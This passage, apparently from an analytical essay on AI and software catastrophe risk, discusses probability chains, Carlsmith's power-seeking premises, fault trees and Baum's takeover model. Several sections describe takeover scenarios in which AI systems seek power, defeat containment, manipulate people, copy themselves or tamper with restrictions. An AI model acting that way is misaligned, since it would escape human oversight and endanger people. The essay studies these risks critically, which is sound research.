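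Computer networks seem to count against the hypothesis, because they have become more complex and remained robust. Manheim accepts this, but says that engineers designed them to survive the faults they expected, which gives less protection against others. He also admits that the hypothesis would fail if new technology made critical systems sturdier, if society became rich enough to afford plenty of backups, or if hidden weaknesses became easy to find. The claim that collapse is "almost certain" is weaker than it sounds, because it sets no time limit. Even a yearly risk of one in 100,000 would make collapse almost certain eventually, but it would matter little to anyone planning for the next 50 years. Manheim gives good reasons to look for shared weaknesses and keep older methods available, but not to expect collapse by any particular date.

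### The full list

Adding what Wood left out, and combining the conditions that can substitute for one another, gives six conditions for a global catastrophe caused by software:

1. *Cause:* a fault, a gap in the specification, an intruder, a malicious owner or a harmful objective leads one or more systems to act harmfully.
2. *Influence:* their outputs change events outside the computer.
3. *Access:* those events release something dangerous or withhold something people need.
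4. *Failure to stop it:* people don't halt the harmful action in time. Opacity, anticipation and speed all make this more likely, as do a large number of simultaneous plans and dependence on the system.
5. *Reach:* the harm affects enough people, through a shared flaw, a means of spreading, or a weapon powerful enough to kill millions at once.
6. *Failure to recover:* people can't contain or repair the damage before it passes the catastrophic threshold.

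The fourth and sixth conditions are separate because stopping software doesn't undo what it has done, as the CrowdStrike outage showed.

If all six conditions hold in the same event, a global catastrophe follows, though partly because the last two nearly define one. Critics can also use the longer list to argue that the harm will always stay local or that people will always recover in time, two arguments that Wood didn't offer them. NotPetya's spread to 65 countries is strong evidence against the first argument, but Johansmeyer's record supports the second, at least for damage that leaves the hardware intact.

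## From conditions to a probability

To turn a list of conditions into a probability, an estimator multiplies the chance of the first condition by the chance of each later one, given that all the earlier ones hold:

P(*A* and *B* and *C*) = P(*A*) × P(*B* given *A*) × P(*C* given *A* and *B*)

The probability that a system meets all five of Wood's conditions depends heavily on how meeting some of them changes its chance of meeting the others. Suppose that 30 per cent of the software systems in some group meet each condition. If the conditions are independent, so that meeting some does not change the chance of meeting the others, then 0.3⁵ = 0.0024 of the systems meet all five, or about 1 in 400. Now suppose that 30 per cent meet the first condition, and that a system that meets the earlier conditions has an 80 per cent chance of meeting each later one. The share is then 0.3 × 0.8⁴ = 0.12,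 or about 1 in 8, which is fifty times as large.

The second calculation is closer to the truth for capable, connected systems, because one decision often creates several of the conditions. A power company may connect a program to its switches because the program reacts faster than the staff, which gives the program both access and speed. Companies also have the most reason to give wide access to their most capable models, which are hard to explain and relatively good at predicting people. But dependence between the conditions can also lower the share. If a reactor's designers allow only simple, well-tested software near the controls, software with access to the hazard is less likely to be opaque, and the true share could be below 1 in 400.

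Neither figure is the probability of a catastrophe, which also depends on the conditions Wood left out: a cause, reach and a failure to recover. An estimate also needs a period, since a 1 per cent chance per year is a much higher risk than a 1 per cent chance per century.

### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) contains the best-known calculation of this kind. Carlsmith estimated the chance that AI systems permanently take power from humanity by 2070, giving each premise a probability assuming the earlier ones were true.

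| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI systems that plan, understand power and outdo the best humans at tasks that confer it | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
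| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate from about 5 per cent to more than 10 per cent. Small changes to the probabilities of his premises can have this effect because they are multiplied together. Raising each of the first five by 15 per cent of its value (from 40 to 46 per cent, for example) doubles the answer. Carlsmith called the original estimate "highly-unstable" and said that his premises were too imprecise for a prediction market.

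Some critics think long chains of conditions make a risk look too small, an error that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky named the multiple-stage fallacy. One reason is that people hesitate to call anything nearly certain. If six steps each have a 98 per cent chance, the product is 89 per cent, but a cautious estimator who writes down 80 per cent for each will get 26 per cent. Estimators may also judge each step without assuming that the earlier ones have happened. And a chain leaves out any route to the same disaster that skips one of its steps.

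Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made this criticism in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Carlsmith had also written a version with only three premises: people can build such systems, safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive, and the dangerous ones disempower humanity. Soares gave these premises probabilities of 85, 95 and 95 per cent, which multiply to 77 per cent. He thought this total was probably still too low, partly because he had answered quickly without properly correcting for the fallacy, and partly because a catastrophe might not fit all three premises.

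The length of the chain doesn't explain much of this disagreement. Carlsmith got about 5 per cent from three premises as well as from six, though he may have chosen the three figures to match. He and Soares disagree about how hard it will be to make the systems safe and whether people could stop them. Assuming the earlier premises are true doesn't always make the later ones more probable. By the fifth premise, AI systems have done a trillion dollars of damage, which shows that they are dangerous but also gives everyone a warning. Carlsmith points out that frightening failures could lead to recalls, new laws or even worldwide bans, much as nuclear accidents led some countries to build fewer nuclear power stations.

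Vague conditions can cause the opposite error. Wood's third condition, as he words it, holds for almost any large program, so an estimator could reasonably give it 95 per cent. But software that is dangerous because nobody can predict it has to meet a much stronger condition. Someone who uses the weak reading to choose the probabilities and the strong reading to draw the conclusion will get a number that is far too high. If five independent conditions each have a probability of 90 per cent on the weak reading and 30 per cent on the strong one, their combined probability is 59 per cent on the weak reading and 0.24 per cent on the strong one. Precise wording reduces this problem, but Carlsmith warns that overly precise wording leaves out scenarios that ought to count.

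### What "all such systems" demands

Wood's challenge to people who dismiss the risk concerns *all* dangerous software systems. There is a good mathematical reason for this, which is that tiny risks add up over many systems. Shovelain and Turchin (2018), in *The Probability of a Global Catastrophe*, give the formula. If *n* independent groups each have a probability *p* of causing a catastrophe in any one period, the chance of at least one catastrophe in *T* periods is

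1 − (1 − *p*)^(*nT*)

If each of 100,000 systems independently has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe during its lifetime, the probability that at least one of them does so is about 63 per cent. A catastrophe would therefore be more likely than not even if each system had been proved 99.999 per cent safe.

That result requires the systems to fail independently, and many don't. Suppose all 100,000 rely on the same safeguard, which has a 1 per cent chance of being flawed. If it is flawed, each system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. Otherwise, none of them can. Each system's overall risk is still 1 in 100,000, but the chance of at least one catastrophe falls from 63 per cent to about 1 per cent, because a catastrophe can happen only if the safeguard is flawed.

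In that case, however, the calculation gives about a hundred simultaneous failures. Security specialist Bruce Schneier writes in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* (2023) that he worries about AI and robots because they affect the world physically and are vulnerable to "class breaks", in which one flaw defeats every system of a certain kind. Sharing a safeguard therefore makes failure less likely, but makes it more likely that a failure will be large enough to count as a global catastrophe. The greater chance of a large failure may matter more when no single system could kill millions.

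Multiplying the risk from one system by the number of all systems gives the total risk only if that risk is an average over all of them. The world has far more than 100,000 software systems, but very few have access to anything that could kill millions of people, and fewer still would be hard to stop. If only ten of the 100,000 could cause a catastrophe, and each had a 1 in 100,000 chance of doing so, the total risk would be 1 in 10,000.

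Wood can fairly demand proof about every system from someone who claims that there is no risk. But people who dismiss a risk usually mean that it is too small to act on, and that claim doesn't require such proof. Passengers board aircraft although nobody can show that every flight will land safely. Even a dangerous system that escapes its constraints might do little harm. People who dismiss the risk as small do need a rough idea of how many systems could cause a catastrophe, how likely each is to do so, and how far they share weaknesses. Saying that most software is harmless doesn't provide any of these.

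### Fault trees

A simple chain treats every step as necessary, which is wrong when some steps can replace others. People might fail to stop a system because it acts too fast, predicts what they will do, starts too many plans at once, or has become too important to switch off. If each of these has a 20 per cent chance and they are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59 per cent. A chain that required all four would give a probability of only 0.16 per cent.

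Engineers handle this with a *fault tree*, a method they have long used for nuclear power stations. The outcome they fear is at the top, and its possible causes branch out below. An AND gate means the event above it happens only if all the events below it do, so their probabilities multiply. An OR gate means any one of the events below it is enough.

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew such a tree for one kind of disaster, in which people build a "seed" AI that repeatedly improves itself until it far surpasses them. An AND gate joins six conditions:

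1. It is possible for an AI to become superintelligent in this way.
2. People build a seed AI.
3. Containment fails.
4. People's attempts to give the AI safe goals fail.
5. The AI doesn't make its own goals safe.
6. Nothing deters it from acting on unsafe goals.

OR gates appear lower down. For example, people might build the seed AI by creating a new design or by copying a human brain. Copying a brain needs an AND gate, because they would have to scan it, convert the scan into digital form and run the simulation.

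Barrett and Baum didn't always know whether to draw an AND gate or an OR gate. Developers might make an AI's goals safe by choosing good goals, by keeping those goals from changing, by keeping the AI open to correction, or by some other measure. If any one of these is enough, safety fails only when all four fail, but if all four are needed, safety fails when any one does. If each measure independently has a 50 per cent chance of failing, the chance that safety fails is 6 per cent in the first case and 94 per cent in the second. Barrett and Baum labelled such gates "AND/OR?" and suggested giving each possibility a probability. If the two cases are equally likely, the overall chance of failure is 50 per cent, but that figure mostly reflects not knowing whether one measure is enough or all four are needed.

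They put no probabilities in their tree because they thought doing so rigorously would take much more research. A tree without numbers can still help people decide where to intervene. Blocking any one branch under an AND gate prevents the event above it, while under an OR gate every branch must be blocked. Chin also maps the steps from hazard to harm without numbers, to find where people could interrupt them. Neither method can capture the unforeseen interactions that Perrow described in complex, tightly coupled systems.

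Baum's later model of takeover by language models is much simpler. Baum writes the risk as

*R* = *P*ₜ × *P*ₖ

where *P*ₜ is the probability that AI systems are *able* to take over, and *P*ₖ is the probability that they do so, with catastrophic results, if they are able. The first factor depends on the six abilities on his list of seven characteristics, and the second on whether the systems have dangerous goals.

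The probabilities of the six abilities can't simply be multiplied to give *P*ₜ, because the abilities help one another. A system that is good at manipulating people can trick them into revealing passwords, which makes hacking easier, and one that earns money can pay for the other activities. The two factors are also connected. Baum considers the hopeful possibility that a language model has no real understanding of the outside world and so would never have the goal of controlling it. Such a model would probably be unable to take over either, and one that understood the world well enough to do so might also have dangerous goals. Choosing a small number for each factor separately and multiplying them could therefore understate the risk.

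Baum gives no value for *R*. Researchers often estimate such values by asking experts, but he advises caution because there are some questions that nobody understands at an expert level. The probability of a takeover may be one of them. An average of many guesses can look precise even if none of the guessers had good evidence.

### What a clean record shows

History also gives an upper limit on the probability. Companies began selling computers about 75 years ago, and no software has caused a global catastrophe since. The arithmetic is the same as for the Therac-25's hours of use without a failure. By the *rule of three*, after *n* trials without an event, the upper limit on the risk per trial is about 3/*n*, with 95 per cent confidence. Treating each year as a trial gives 3/75, or 4 per cent a year.

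An upper limit of 4 per cent a year is not very reassuring, because a risk that high would mean about a 64 per cent chance of a catastrophe in the next 25 years. The record is also consistent with a risk of zero, so it provides only an upper limit, not an estimate.

Even the ceiling is valid only if the risk has stayed constant. In the 1950s, software controlled very little equipment, and nobody had AI agents that could break into companies. If the last ten years are the only ones that resemble the years ahead, the ceiling rises to about 26 per cent a year (the shortcut gives 30, because it is less accurate for so few years). The costs of past cyberattacks, which were far below the catastrophic level, are better evidence for the sceptic, but using them requires an assumption about how much worse future attacks could be.

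Physicists once made a mistake in reasoning from a much longer record without a catastrophe. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York State, some people worried that it might create "strangelets", hypothetical particles that could convert ordinary matter and destroy the Earth. A group of physicists replied that cosmic rays had been causing similar collisions on the Moon for billions of years without destroying it.

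*A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* examines the physicists' calculation. If the collider were almost certain to cause a disaster, cosmic rays should have produced at least 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, and the Moon's chance of surviving would have been about e^(−10,000), or practically zero. The Moon's survival therefore rules out a high risk. But if the collider's risk were 1 in 10,000, the expected number of dangerous strangelets would be only one, and the Moon's chance of surviving would have been e^(−1), or 37 per cent. On the physicists' most cautious assumptions, the Moon's survival couldn't exclude a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying the Earth, which they had called "a comfortable margin of error".

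### When the argument itself may be wrong

Any calculated probability depends on the argument that produced it. *Probing the Improbable* (2008) considers a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Strictly, the report gives only the chance of a catastrophe *if its argument is sound*. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the soundness of the argument. Then

P(*X*) = P(*X* given *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* given not *A*) × P(not *A*)

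Suppose the argument looks very solid, with only a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw, and that the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed is also 1 in 1,000. The second part of the sum is then one in a million, a thousand times the report's own figure. AECL's safety analysis of the Therac-25, which left out programming errors, failed in this way.

The formula also applies to alarming estimates. Someone who thinks Soares's argument has a 30 per cent chance of being unsound, and who would put the risk at 1 per cent if it were, should arrive at about 54 per cent instead of 77. This correction is proportionally much smaller than it can be for a tiny probability, which doubts about an argument can raise a thousandfold.

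There may also be no known way to test the argument. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) examine the claim that almost any goal, if an AI pursues it to the extreme, would lead to human extinction. They ask what a mathematical model would need to test a common argument for this claim, without saying whether the claim is true. They compare the problem to a dispute about whether a rocket will miss the Moon because the Moon moves. A model in which the Moon stands still can't settle that dispute, however exact the rest of the model is.

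A model that could test the argument about AI would have to meet five conditions:

- Its makers have at least tried to represent reality accurately.
- Human concerns are not built in as simple labels. A model in which the AI chooses between two buttons marked "help" and "harm" assumes away the difficulty of specifying what people want.
- The AI can change or dismantle almost anything in its surroundings.
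- Some outcomes represent human extinction.
- The AI has a way around restrictions, for example by persuading people, copying itself, tampering with the restriction, or doing something its designers hadn't thought of.

Each of these conditions makes a model harder to solve. Experts can find and prove the best strategy in a simple game, but such games leave out most of the conditions. The real world meets all five, and nobody can calculate the best strategy in it. Building a powerful AI to see what happens would create the danger under investigation. Kovarik and colleagues therefore suggest that current scientific methods might be unable to detect the risk, if it exists.

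This is a reason to distrust simple models that appear to disprove the risk as well as those that appear to prove it. But Kovarik and colleagues have shown only that a good model would probably be very complex, not that one is impossible, and they assume an AI with unlimited power to pursue its goal. They also hope that researchers can divide the question into smaller ones and study those separately. This is already possible for many software catastrophes. Without modeling the whole world, researchers have measured how fast a worm spreads and how long operators take to respond.

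### Whether such numbers should guide policy

In a 2024 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that governments should not base policy on estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. A forecaster can base a probability on how often something has happened before, as car insurers do, or on a well-tested theory, as astronomers do for asteroids. There are no past cases of extinction by AI, and no such theory to predict it, so the estimates rest on personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that this isn't enough to justify restricting what people may do, because governments should be able to support restrictions with reasons that those who disagree can examine.

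It is also hard to check whether a forecaster is good at judging rare disasters. Suppose that one forecaster gives each of 100 independent disasters a 1 per cent chance, a second gives each a 0.01 per cent chance, and none of them happens. This result favours the second forecaster only weakly, because even if the first were right, there would be a 37 per cent chance that none happened. A good record of forecasting elections and inflation also reveals little about this skill, because those questions rarely involve probabilities so close to zero.

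Carlsmith had already partly replied to this. He wrote that when people care about the future and can influence it, their actions often amount to bets on what will happen, even if they don't state a forecast. A government that doesn't require manual backups for its power grid is betting that it won't need them, and this bet is harder to criticise if no probability is stated. Carlsmith also prefers a rough figure to a phrase like "significant risk", which different people can use to mean very different things.

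Many decisions depend only on whether a probability is above some threshold. Suppose that manual backups cost $1 billion a year and would halve the chance of a software catastrophe that costs $10 trillion. They are worth buying if the yearly chance of that catastrophe is above 1 in 5,000. Officials who disagree about whether it is 1 in 50 or 1 in 1,000 can still agree to buy the backups, because both estimates are above the threshold. The backups would also be useful in storms.

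Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is much stronger against drastic measures. Baum discusses Yudkowsky's proposal for a worldwide ban on training more advanced language models, which governments would enforce by bombing data centres if necessary. Some leading AI developers are in countries with nuclear weapons, so enforcing the ban might start a nuclear war. To justify the ban, a government would have to show that it would prevent more danger than it creates, which requires good estimates of both risks. Estimates are extremely uncertain even for nuclear war by false alarm, where researchers have real alarms to study.
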